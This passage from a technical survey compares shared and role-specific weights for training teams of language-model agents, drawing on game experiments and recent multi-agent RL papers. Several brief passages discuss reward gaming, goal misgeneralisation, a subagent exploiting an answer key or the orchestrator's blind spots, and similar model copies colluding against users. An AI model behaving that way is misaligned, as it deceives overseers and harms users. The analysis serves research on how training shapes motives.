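A label supplies that. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that labels let a single policy reproduce any collection of separate ones. They attach the agent's identity $i$ to its observation $\omega$ and define the shared policy as

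$$\pi\big((\omega, i), a\big) = \pi_i(\omega, a).$$

When each agent's input includes a unique label, no two agents can receive the same input, so the shared policy can use the label to act as that agent's own policy would. In Kuba and colleagues' game, labelled agents can learn the rule "pick 0 if your number is in the first half", which gives the shared policy the full reward of 1.

A role prompt is such a label. The orchestrator and a subagent have different instructions at the start of their contexts, so one language model can in principle represent any pair of policies for the two roles. Kuba and colleagues also object that sharing requires all agents to have the same set of actions. Terry and colleagues get around this by padding the smaller sets, and the problem hardly arises for language models because every role writes text. In Chen and colleagues' system, one model plays all three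 roles, even though the selector may write only document numbers and a few other symbols while the other two roles use the full vocabulary.

A role prompt does not distinguish two instances of the same role. If the orchestrator told both subagents to "choose one of the two events and find its date", they would have identical contexts and would choose different events at most half the time, just like the two unlabelled agents. Giving each role its own weights wouldn't fix this, because both would still run on the same subagent model. Their contexts have to differ, so the orchestrator can assign the canal to one subagent and the railroad to the other, number the subagents, or let them read each other's messages. In Avalon-M1, the CEO gives each specialist a role such as "Data Engineer" and a description of it. Zarov and colleagues compare the shared weights to a gene pool, in which training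 reinforces the specialist roles that succeed.

Terry and colleagues' proof concerns what a shared policy can represent. It doesn't show that training will find the optimal policies, although they describe it as showing that labels allow "convergence to optimal policies". A network could be able to represent two very different roles and still fail to learn them if their gradients keep pulling its weights in opposite directions.

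### What experiments with games found

Researchers studied these effects in games before anyone trained teams of language models this way. They mostly used small networks that started from random weights, and some of their results concern weight sharing among identical agents more than between roles.

In five video games where agents see images, Terry and colleagues compared unlabelled images with four ways of marking the agent's type, such as adding an all-black or all-white layer or inverting the colours. They used an automated search to tune the labelling method together with the other training settings, then retrained the ten best combinations for each game. In Prospector, where bankers and prospectors have different jobs, all ten used labels, and the best three used the black or white layer. In Entombed Cooperative, where two identical agents work together, six of the ten had no label,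 although the best one had a label. So labels seem to matter much more when agents have different jobs.

The evidence is fairly weak. The best Pong agents still lost almost every point to the built-in opponent. A software bug may also have delayed some observations by one frame, though the researchers doubt that it affected the results. Every agent in these tests used shared weights, so the tests don't compare labelled sharing with separate networks.

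In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) did make that comparison. They trained teams with one network per agent, one network for all agents, and one network for all agents with an identity label. They also tested their own method, which gives each group of similar agents a network. The method first lets the agents act at random and trains a model to predict each agent's next observation and reward from a short code for that agent. It then groups agents with similar codes. The groups matched the agents' true types in every environment. In language-model terms, this method gives role-specific weights, since only copies of the same role share a network.

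The table shows the best average returns from some of their tests. Higher is better, so −180 beats −612.

| Task | One network per agent | One per type of agent | One for all, with labels | One for all, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks: 15 agents, 3 types | −190 | −180 | −221 | −612 |
| Coloured landmarks: 30 agents, 5 types with different sensors | −398 | −374 | −948 | −1,423 |
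| Warehouse: 16 robots, 2 types | 0.3 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 1.0 |
| StarCraft: 10 units, 3 types | 72.3 | 179.5 | 168.4 | 128.8 |

In the landmark tasks, each agent must move to the landmark of its own colour, but it cannot see its own colour. Separate networks learn this easily, since each agent always goes to the same colour. A shared network without agent labels cannot tell the agents apart, so it sends them all to a compromise position. Labels supply the missing information, but with five types of agent the shared network still did far worse than one network per type.

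Christianos and colleagues checked whether the labelled network was too small. They widened it as the number of colours grew, keeping about 18,000 parameters for each colour, and it still failed to learn these simple tasks. They conjecture that the cause is interference, in which learning for one agent disrupts what the network has learned for others. Such interference would follow from summing the gradients when $g_o \cdot g_w$ is negative. The failure also illustrates the gap in Terry and colleagues' result, since a labelled network could represent the right policies here but training did not find them.

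In the warehouse task, by contrast, sharing weights helped. The robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf of the right colour, which rarely happens by chance. With one network per robot, 16 robots learned almost nothing. A shared network learns from every robot's successes, and with labels it did much better. One network per type did better still, because it pooled the experience of similar robots without mixing the types.

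Only the StarCraft task gave all agents a common reward, so it is the closest to team training. Its ten units are of three types, one of which heals allies instead of attacking. Even the unlabelled shared network beat separate networks on this task. Christianos and colleagues call this surprising and offer two explanations. The task may require the units to act very similarly, such as by attacking the same enemy. Sharing may also play "a previously underrated role" in working out what a common reward implies for each agent.

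The second explanation would support the idea that shared weights help a model learn from a team reward. But the network per type (179.5) and the labelled network for all units (168.4) effectively tied, since the latter's score had a standard deviation of about 30 across training runs. Both did much better than one network per unit. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from pooling experience among units of the same type, which a system with role-specific weights still does.

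A common reward with shared weights can work very well without a method for assigning credit among agents. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) applied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO modifies, to four groups of cooperative games. All agents received the same reward, and they shared one policy network and one value network wherever their observations and actions had the same form. This simple method matched or beat more specialised ones in most of the games. On one hard StarCraft map, it won 88% of games, while QMix, a method that learns how each agent's value contributes to the team's, won 9%. In a football exercise with corner kicks, it scored in 66% of attempts and QMix in 16%. In two-player Hanabi, a card game, it matched the specialised methods.

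Zarov and colleagues cite this result as a precedent for giving every agent in Avalon-M1 the same advantage. It is better evidence for the common reward than for shared weights. According to Christianos and colleagues, QMix also shares parameters, so the comparison with QMix doesn't test sharing. Yu and colleagues report that sharing made learning more efficient, but that comparison was with separate parameters for each agent, not for each type of agent. They also turned sharing off in the one task where the agents differed in kind, a communication task, and their method still performed well. An orchestrator and its subagents are more like the agents in that task than like a squad of identical soldiers.

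Kuba and colleagues found clearer disadvantages to sharing weights. All the methods won every game on the three StarCraft maps they tried, so they suspected that StarCraft was too easy to show differences. They then used simulated robots in which each agent controls one part of the body, such as a leg. Their method, which gives each agent its own policy and updates the agents in turn, beat the shared-weight versions of PPO in every task, and its lead grew with the number of agents. Because their method differs from those versions in other ways too, they also tested it with shared weights. In tasks with two and six agents, sharing made training noisier and the final policies worse, and the drop in performance was larger with six. Their method also beat PPO with separate weights, so updating the agents in turn seems to matter too.

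These results may not carry over to language models. A small game-playing network has to learn from scratch that a label should change its behaviour. A pretrained language model already follows a role prompt before reinforcement learning starts, so it may suffer less from interference. It also starts with much of the general skill that the warehouse robots had to learn by pooling their experience, so it may gain less from sharing weights.

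The first direct comparisons in language models revise the older finding that sharing speeds up learning. Zeng and colleagues found that workflows learned faster and usually reached a higher peak with one adapter per type of role than with one adapter for all roles. The results may have reversed partly because the researchers compared different arrangements. In the games, sharing was faster mainly in comparison with a separate network for every agent, while Zeng and colleagues' parallel instances of a role pool their experience whether or not the roles share an adapter. They also describe AT-GRPO, another method for training teams of language models, in which the better arrangement depends on the task and the size of the model.

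## Arguments for and against a team-level objective from shared weights

Analyzing the gradient shows how an update from one role affects another, but not what the model learns from several roles combined. A model trained as both orchestrator and subagent might learn two separate sets of skills, or a single disposition to help the team in any role. There are three main reasons to expect a single disposition. The network could use one internal estimate of what helps the run, it is trained in both roles, and each instance can predict that the others will decide as it does. Most of the support for these arguments comes from work on other questions.

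### One estimate of what helps the run

Suppose the network learns to estimate whether an action will help the run succeed. The orchestrator could use this estimate to choose the next subtask, and a subagent could use it to decide whether to mention that two sources disagree about the canal's date. With shared weights, success in either role would strengthen the same computation. A shared model is also trained on more varied situations. A model that only looks up dates can get its reward by following a rule like "give the date and the source". If it also had to plan and judge answers, it would need many such rules, and one general rule about helping the run might be easier to learn.

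This argument is an extrapolation. Mo and colleagues' interest in training one model in several roles concerned its accuracy, not its aims.

The closest formal work is *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022). It studies games in which all players receive the same payoff and some or all of them must use the same strategy. Players with the same strategy can still behave differently, because a strategy can depend on the situation. If the designer has to fix the strategy before knowing who will get which role, the strategy must cover every role. Emmons and colleagues compare this to choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", and expect such cases to be common when AI systems share learned parameters.

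In their main theorem, they prove that if no small change made by all the players together can improve a shared strategy, then no single player can raise the team's payoff by switching to another strategy. Suppose that one player could help by switching to a different action, and that each of two players makes that switch with a probability of 1%. Exactly one of them switches in about 2% of games, which helps, and both switch in only 0.01%, which might hurt. If the probability is small enough, the gain outweighs the harm, so a small joint change would improve the strategy, which contradicts the starting assumption.

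In theory, then, a shared model can reach a point where no instance could serve the team better by changing alone, but so can models with role-specific weights. When each player has its own strategy, the team's expected payoff is linear in that strategy's probabilities, so if a player would help the team by switching completely, a small step in that direction would help too. The theorem shows only that sharing a strategy preserves this property. Separate strategies can also allow improvements that a shared one rules out. In 36% to 60% of the randomly generated games, depending on their size, the best shared strategy was a random mixture that players could improve by changing in different directions. All these results concern behaviour within one game, so they can't show what a trained network would do in another.

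The main counterargument is that separate models receive the same team reward, so a subagent with its own weights can also estimate what helps the run. Whether or not the weights are shared, that estimate is limited by the information in the subagent's context. A subagent that never sees the user's question may have no better way to help the run than to do its assignment well.

### Experience of both roles

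A model may learn from working as a subagent which instructions are easy to misread, and from working as an orchestrator that a date given without supporting detail is hard to check. With shared weights, the model could use what it learned in each role when working in the other.

Gul and Artzi (2024), in *CoGen*, make a similar argument about producing and understanding language. They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to play a guessing game with people, in which a speaker describes one of ten abstract shapes and a listener tries to pick it out. The model played both roles, but always with a human partner, so applying their results to teams of models is an extrapolation.

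Gul and Artzi connected the roles in two ways. The first, joint inference, lets the model consult the other role before it acts. As listener, it scores each image $t$ for a description $u$ by

$$\sqrt{P_{\text{listener}}(t \mid u)\; P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid t)}.$$

Suppose the listener gives one image a probability of 0.4 and another 0.5. If the speaker would write this description with probability 0.09 for the first image and 0.01 for the second, the combined scores are about 0.19 and 0.07, so the model picks the first. The second technique, data sharing, reuses successful games as training examples for the opposite role. If the model correctly guesses what a person meant by "a swan facing right", that game also trains it to use the phrase as a speaker.

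After four rounds of play, with retraining between rounds, the full system identified the right image 72.8% of the time, and people did so from the system's descriptions 78.1% of the time. The baseline, which used neither technique, reached about 58% and 61%, respectively. Gul and Artzi describe using one model for both roles, so the baseline appears to share weights too. The gain therefore comes from the two techniques, and both would work with separate models, which could exchange training examples and score each other's candidates.

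The experiment even provides some evidence against the argument. In the first round, before the model had trained on any of its own games, its accuracy as a listener rose from 42.6% to 53.3% with joint inference, in which the software makes the model consult the other role. The model therefore had useful knowledge as a speaker that it didn't use as a listener without joint inference. If playing both roles were enough for a model to use one role's knowledge in the other, joint inference should have added little.

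Role prompts could have the same effect in a team. They can produce quite different behaviour from one set of weights, so a model prompted as a subagent may make little use of what it learned as an orchestrator. Even if it does, the ability to predict what the orchestrator needs can serve aims other than the team's. For example, a subagent that knows how an orchestrator checks answers also knows which mistakes the orchestrator is likely to miss.

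### Instances that expect each other to decide alike

Instances of one model may also have a reason to cooperate that strangers lack. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 more. But suppose a player expects the other to make the same choice with probability $b$, and otherwise to cooperate. Defecting then has an expected payoff of

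$$b \cdot 1 + (1-b) \cdot 4 = 4 - 3b,$$

which is less than 3 whenever $b$ is above one third. A player that expects enough similarity should cooperate. The reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice is only evidence about the other's and doesn't cause it.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. They gave nine models a Prisoner's Dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. At 100% similarity, six models always cooperated, but GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

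This is direct evidence about language models, but not about models trained together as orchestrator and subagent. It also doesn't point to a team-level objective. Kundu and colleagues found that, in the models' written reasoning, maximising the player's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while maximising the total payoff was mostly absent. The models seem to have cooperated largely because they expected it to increase their own payoffs.

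Sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for such cooperation. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies need the same instructions as well as the same base model, but an orchestrator and a subagent have different instructions. Their guarantee also weakens as teams grow. With nine agents and 95% similarity between each pair, it allows an equilibrium in which each player's payoff falls short of the best common strategy's by up to about 34% of the range of possible payoffs. Even models from different developers scored between 62% and 99% on almost all the similarity measures. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason the same way, rather than on whether it was the same model. Two models trained separately from one base might well expect each other to reason the same way.

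*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that separate policies with separate payoffs can cooperate if they can observe how similar they are. In one example, each policy cooperates only when the measured difference between the two is at or below its own threshold. The measurement is the gap between their thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and get 3 each. If one policy lowers its threshold to 0.9, it cooperates 80% of the time, but the other now cooperates only 90% of the time. The first policy's payoff falls to

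$$3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9,$$

so it has no reason to change.

When the policies started at random and each learned to maximize its own payoff against the other, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria after pretraining that taught them to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies. So practice with copies can influence how a policy later treats a similar partner, even when each has its own payoff. But this pretraining directly taught the policies to treat copies differently from random policies, which a shared outcome reward does not do.

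Without a team reward, ordinary training can teach copies to defect against each other, for the same reason that it discouraged the canal subagent from giving its warning. In the game above, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so copies learn to defect if each learns only from its own payoff and to cooperate if they learn from the total.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, report a similar contrast in language models. They trained four copies of one model to work without assigned roles. In one task, each copy holds a private number and at least one copy must submit the full sorted list. The copies can message each other but don't have to. They learned to coordinate when training rewarded the team, but not when it rewarded each copy for its own success, even though they shared weights in both cases. Jha and colleagues conclude that individual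 rewards create a social dilemma. A likely reason is that writing a message uses the sender's tokens, which lowers its reward, while the copies that read it benefit.

When instances share an outcome reward, none can gain at another's expense, so they face no dilemma that similarity could resolve. The argument matters more after training, when instances might have separate interests. Instances that expect each other to decide alike might also find it easier to cooperate against someone outside the group. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties.

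### Several goals fit the same reward

All three arguments face a further difficulty, because training rewards behaviour and several motives can produce the same behaviour. A canal subagent that returns the right date might be trying to give the user a correct answer, get a high score from the grader, finish its own assignment, or follow its instructions. These goals may lead to the same search in ordinary episodes, but they lead to different actions if the subagent finds the grader's answer key or an error outside its assignment. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

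Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes this process with a "behavioural selection model". Its central principle is that AI systems should tend to have motives that make them behave in ways that cause training to select those motives. A wish to help the team, a wish to score well and a set of local rules all fit this description if they lead to high-scoring episodes. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

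The principle suggests that sharing weights might affect what a team of models learns. Suppose a subagent gets good results by ending every search as soon as it finds one plausible answer. The same habit might ruin an orchestrator's work, because the orchestrator would accept the first answer it received. If one model played both roles, bad episodes as orchestrator would weaken the habit, whereas a separate subagent model could keep it. Sharing would therefore favor motives that work in both roles. But the shared model could also learn to stop early only when prompted as a subagent, which would score just as well.

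The selection model doesn't establish which motive a system ends up with. According to the follow-up post, the selection model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI system's motives. For example, a language model might reason its way from "I should help the orchestrator" to a broader principle, but it could do so with or without shared weights.

### Predictions an experiment could check

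A fair test would compare a shared-weight system with an otherwise identical one that has role-specific weights, and both with their untrained base model. A third system, with shared weights but a separate reward for each role, would isolate the effect of sharing. Jha and colleagues compared team and individual rewards for a shared policy, but didn't test role-specific weights.

The two sides then make different predictions about situations that training didn't cover.

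| Test | If sharing teaches a team-level objective | If sharing adds nothing to the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model takes over one of the roles | The shared model puts the team's result first more often than the separate models do | Both systems do so about equally often |
| Each model takes a role that neither system trained for, such as reviewer | The shared model raises problems that affect the final result more often | Both systems raise such problems about equally often |
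| Completing a subtask as instructed would harm the team's result | The shared subagent protects the result more often | Both subagents do so about equally often |
| The prompt states that each instance will be scored only on its own answer | The shared model keeps helping others more often, even at a cost to its own score | Both systems reduce their help by about the same amount |

Changing the partner also distinguishes between two of the arguments for sharing weights. If a shared model has learned a general estimate of what helps the run, it should keep helping an unfamiliar partner. If it helps because it expects its partner to decide as it does, it should help less when it learns that the partner is a different model. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the partner the same and changing only its description in the prompt. Jha and colleagues tested their trained swarms with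 up to sixteen agents instead of four, but the new members were still copies of the same policy.

Swapping the orchestrator's and subagent's models would be a limited test of whether sharing weights teaches a team-level objective. In a shared system, the swap changes nothing, since both roles use the same model. With one model per role, each model would have to do a job it had never practised. The shared system would probably do better, but that could be due to skill alone and not a team-level objective. Testing both systems in a role that is new to them avoids most of this problem, especially if the experimenter measures each model's choices as well as its accuracy.

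A subagent's behavior can be hard to interpret when its subtask conflicts with the team's result. If the railroad subagent corrects the canal date in the shared folder despite being told to return only its own date, it might be acting for the team, or it might generally correct mistakes. Adding cases where a correction makes no difference to the final answer would help tell these apart. The subagent must also see enough of the user's question to know what the team needs, without being told to put the team first.

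An experimenter could test a setting without a team reward by using games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without telling players how similar the other player is. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 in several collective-action games and found that its cooperation often depended on enforcement or on whether cooperating was beneficial within the episode, but they had no version with role-specific weights for comparison.

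## Four comparisons on mathematics, code, planning and search

Zeng and colleagues found that teams usually reached a higher peak with one adapter per type of role, but that result comes from one project with its own workflows and training method. Three other studies also compared shared and separate weights, on mathematics, programming, puzzles and document search. Their results disagree, and this seems to depend less on whether the weights were shared than on how the training methods turned rewards into updates. A fourth study helps separate these two factors because it trained one shared model under several different rewards.

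### Faster learning on 133 problems

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits solving a mathematics problem between two roles. A "meta-thinking" agent writes a strategy, and a reasoning agent follows it to work out the answer. Each writes once in the simple version, but in the longer version they take turns, so the meta-thinking agent can respond to a partial solution, much as an orchestrator would.

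Wan and colleagues' simple version used separate weights. It started from two copies of the same model and trained them in alternation, freezing one while updating the other. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the team averaged 53.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 50.5 for a single agent trained by reinforcement learning. The team had a similar lead with two Llama models. On a different task, judging which of two answers is better, the Qwen team scored slightly lower than the single agent (70.2 against 71.2). So a trained team can beat a trained single agent at mathematics without sharing weights. MATPO's team, which did share weights, also beat a trained single agent at search.

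For the longer version, Wan and colleagues switched to shared weights, mainly for efficiency. With one model, the software doesn't have to swap two models in and out of GPU memory, and it can train on larger batches. To see how the switch affected learning, they trained several configurations on 133 problems, 19 from each of the seven types in the MATH benchmark. All the configurations reached nearly 100% accuracy on those problems, but the shared model did so noticeably faster.

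The shared weights themselves may not be why the shared model's curve rose faster. The shared model learned from both roles at once, while the procedure that Wan and colleagues describe for separate weights updates only one model at a time. Over 100 updates, each separate model would get 50, and the shared model would get all 100, each using text from both roles. That could produce a faster curve even if nothing learned in one role helped the other. The curves also show accuracy on the training problems, so they don't show which version would do better on new ones.

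The two roles also did not receive exactly the same reward. Each got the score for the final answer plus terms of its own, such as a reward for correct formatting. These extra terms can strongly affect what a role learns. In another experiment with separate models, the meta-thinking agent had to choose between breaking the problem into parts, rewriting it, and leaving it alone. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to choose according to the problem's difficulty. A 1-billion-parameter model quickly settled on leaving every problem alone, and Wan and colleagues say it did so to avoid formatting penalties. If they are right, the smaller model learned to protect its own part of the reward by contributing nothing to the team.

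### Nine benchmarks at two model sizes

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, made a much broader comparison, using their training method AT-GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters in three kinds of workflow, each with two roles and at most four turns:

- In programming, a coder writes a program and a tester writes a test case for it. If the program fails the test, both revise their work.
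- In mathematics, a reasoner solves the problem in words and a tool user writes a program that computes the answer. They revise until the two answers agree.
- In puzzles, a tool user writes code that proposes a solution, and a planner checks the code's output and decides on the moves. The puzzles are small Sudoku grids, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Plan-Path (finding a route across a grid with obstacles).

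GRPO compares whole attempts at the same question, but by the second turn those attempts have diverged, so a coder in one attempt sees a different program from the coder in another. In AT-GRPO, Zhao and colleagues instead have the acting role write four candidate outputs from the same context. The software scores the four, computes their advantages relative to one another, and continues the episode with the best one.

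The table shows the percentage of problems that each trained team solved.

| Benchmark | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, role-specific | 8B, shared | 8B, role-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (programming) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
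| CodeContests (programming) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Role-specific weights scored higher in 12 of the 18 comparisons, shared weights scored higher in four, and two were tied. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the task. A model that trains only on its own role's text can specialise, but it misses anything useful in the other role's text. They argue that coding and testing are very different jobs, so specialising helps. In mathematics, though, the tool user also has to reason, so it can benefit from the reasoner's training data. On the puzzles, they say, both arrangements score so close to perfect that the choice hardly matters.

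The programming results fit this account. Role-specific weights matched or beat shared weights on all three benchmarks at both sizes, with an average lead of 2.4 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. (The paper gives 3.05 for the smaller model, which is the average without APPS.) The mathematics results fit less well. The main support is shared weights' 4.4-point lead on OlympiadBench with the smaller model. At 8 billion parameters that lead disappears, and role-specific weights lead on both AIME sets. If overlap between the roles determined whether sharing helps, sharing should have helped at both sizes.

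The AIME scores also call for caution because each year's set has only 30 problems. The 7-point lead on AIME 2024 is about two problems, and the shared model's lead there at the smaller size is one. The tables don't report how much scores vary between training runs.

Changing the comparison group made a far bigger difference than giving each role its own weights. On Sokoban with the larger model, the team reached 30% with ordinary GRPO, 96% with AT-GRPO and shared weights, and 98% with AT-GRPO and separate weights. On CodeContests, ordinary GRPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter team's score from 17.6% before training to 10.3%.

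### Why these results don't isolate the weights

Zhao and colleagues don't use a shared outcome reward. On turn $t$, role $i$ receives

$$r_{t,i} = r^{\text{team}}_t + r^{\text{local}}_{t,i}.$$

In programming, the team reward is the share of hidden reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward depends mostly on the same tests, while the tester's depends on whether a program known to be correct passes the tester's tests. In Plan-Path, most of the planner's local reward is for moves on a shortest route to the goal. The models in both arrangements therefore learned from a mixture of team and individual rewards, so the table can't show what would happen if every role received only the team reward.

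The team's score may have had no effect on the tester. Suppose the tester's four candidate tests get local rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the coder's program passes half of the hidden tests. The program is the same whichever test the tester writes, so each candidate also gets a team reward of 0.5, for totals of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. AT-GRPO subtracts the mean of these totals, which leaves −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, the same values as without the team reward. Using the program's final score instead wouldn't help, because only one of the four candidates is carried into the rest of the episode, so the other three have no final result of their own.

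As the paper describes the algorithm, the tester's incentivised episode is a single turn. Zhao and colleagues justify comparing outputs this early by assuming that an output with a higher immediate reward is never less likely to lead to eventual success. That may be reasonable for a move in a maze, but it's more doubtful for a test case, which helps the team through the corrections the coder makes later.

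One experiment came closer to a shared outcome reward. It removed the task-specific local rewards and rewarded each role only for the puzzle's result and for correct formatting. The 8-billion-parameter team fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. This team evidently used the shared model, because its starting figures match the shared model's in the table above. The paper has no corresponding result for role-specific weights.

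### Swapping the trained models

Zhao and colleagues also swapped the roles of two role-specific models they had trained on Plan-Path. The planner's model wrote the code, and the tool user's model checked the output and chose the moves. Accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. An untrained team of the same size solves 10% of these puzzles and an untrained single agent 5%, so the swap eliminated the team's entire gain from training. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models had learned "distinct and complementary functions".

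The collapse is good evidence that the models had specialised. Each had become much better at its own job but no better at the other, even though both started from the same base model and trained in the same episodes. The collapse is weaker evidence of co-adaptation, where each model depends on habits its partner has learned. If the tool user had only learned to write correct route-finding code, and the planner had only learned to check a route, each would work well with any competent partner, but swapping their jobs would still make the team fail.

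A better test would pair the planner from one training run with the tool user from another, because each model would keep its role. A sharp drop in accuracy would mean the models had learned something that only worked with their original partners.

Another result from the same experiment is more informative about joint strategies. Zhao and colleagues trained the two models separately, each as a single agent, and then put them in the team. They scored 11.0% and 14.5% alone and 16% as a team, while the models that had trained together scored 96%. Training in the team taught the models something that training alone did not. In the transcripts, the tool user had learned to write standard search algorithms, and the planner had learned to interpret and correct their output.

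Still, some of the 80-point gap may come from practice with the workflow. A planner trained alone never receives a tool user's code or output, so it can't learn to check them. Training a planner with a frozen, untrained tool user would give it that practice and show how much of the gap arises only when both models learn.

The shared model reached 96% on the same puzzles at the same size, so the two models didn't need separate weights to learn whatever they learned. A lack of skill is enough to explain the collapse, so it doesn't show that the shared model has a broader objective than the two specialists.

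### One outcome reward, normalised in two ways

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison the question requires. Every role learns from a single outcome reward per episode, whether the roles share one model or each has its own. But the paper also shows that the result can change greatly depending on how the software converts that reward into advantages.

Ordinary GRPO compares every role's reward with the average reward over all the attempts, which works poorly when some roles take part only in certain attempts. Suppose a team makes five attempts at a question and four succeed. The team calls its search agent in only two of the five, perhaps because those looked harder, and one of the two fails. The mean reward over all five is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the search agent's text gets an advantage of +0.5 in the successful attempt and −2 in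 the failed one. On balance, training discourages what the search agent wrote.

Feng and colleagues instead compute the mean and standard deviation for each role from the steps on which that role acted:

$$A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

For the search agent, the mean is now 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so its advantages are +1 and −1. Besides removing the bias, this keeps the updates to a reasonable size. Feng and colleagues prove that ordinary GRPO multiplies the main part of a role's average squared gradient by

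$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe all the attempts. In the example this is $(0.25 + 0.09)/0.16$, or about 2.1. With the role's own statistics, it is always 1.

They tested both methods on mathematics, with a solver that proposes answers and a verifier that accepts them or sends them back for another try. The table shows their own method's average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem, using Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

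| Benchmark | 4B, shared | 4B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.3 | 46.9 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.2 | 60.9 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Average of all six benchmarks | 59.0 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 60.7 |

Separate models did better at the smaller size, and the shared model did better at the larger size. The pattern was the same for the percentage of problems that a team solved at least once in 16 attempts. At the smaller size, this was 73.2% with a shared model and 77.7% with separate models. At the larger size, it was 77.6% with a shared model and 74.2% with separate models.

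The shared model's lead at the larger size comes entirely from AIME 2024. On the other five benchmarks taken together, separate models are ahead by less than 0.2 points. With ordinary GRPO, separate models are ahead on average at both sizes, by 0.7 and 0.3 points. These differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

The pattern also conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' results in mathematics, where sharing did best with the small model and separate weights with the large one. Both sets of results depend heavily on AIME's few problems, so the apparent patterns with model size may not be real. Each role's share of the gradient may also differ between workflows, which could make sharing weights help in one and hurt in another.

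Feng and colleagues suggest that their correction is more necessary for separate models, because models with independent weights drift further apart in behaviour. The results for the smaller models fit this explanation, as the correction added 3.6 points with separate weights and 2.2 with shared ones. But for the larger models, it added 2.6 points with separate weights and 4.5 with shared ones.

Search provides better support for the suggestion. Here a verifier, the closest role to an orchestrator, decides whether the team needs more evidence, calls a search agent if so, and finally calls an answer agent. With Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters and ordinary GRPO, accuracy averaged 41.5 across seven question-answering sets with shared weights and 28.0 with separate weights. The team with separate weights had learned to stop calling the search agent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to unstable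 updates. With their correction, accuracy rose to 43.8 with separate weights and 42.5 with shared weights.

Sharing weights was 13.5 points better under ordinary GRPO but 1.3 points worse after the correction. At 3 billion parameters, the two arrangements were within 0.3 points of each other under either method. So the one large advantage for shared weights in these studies seems to reflect a fault in the training algorithm that happened to affect the shared model less, rather than better teamwork.

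A shared outcome reward also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a team-level objective. The verifier received the team's reward throughout, and it still learned to do without another agent that the team needed.

### One model under several rewards

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) also study document search, with a searcher that collects evidence and a generator that answers from it. Their method allows either shared or separate weights. In the main experiments, they train one model to play both roles and add the two roles' losses before updating the weights.

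They argue against giving both roles the score of the final answer, because each role is then penalized for the other's mistakes. In their method, the generator may decline to answer if the evidence looks inadequate, and a separate check determines whether the evidence was sufficient, usually by searching the documents for the known answer. The rewards are as follows.

| Evidence | Generator | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
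|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Answers wrongly | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Declines | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Answers anyway | 0 | 0 |

The searcher and the generator share all their weights but have different rewards. If the searcher finds a page with the canal's opening date and the generator misreads it, the searcher still gets full reward even though the team failed. If the searcher finds nothing useful and the generator declines to answer, the generator gets full reward, although the user gets no answer.

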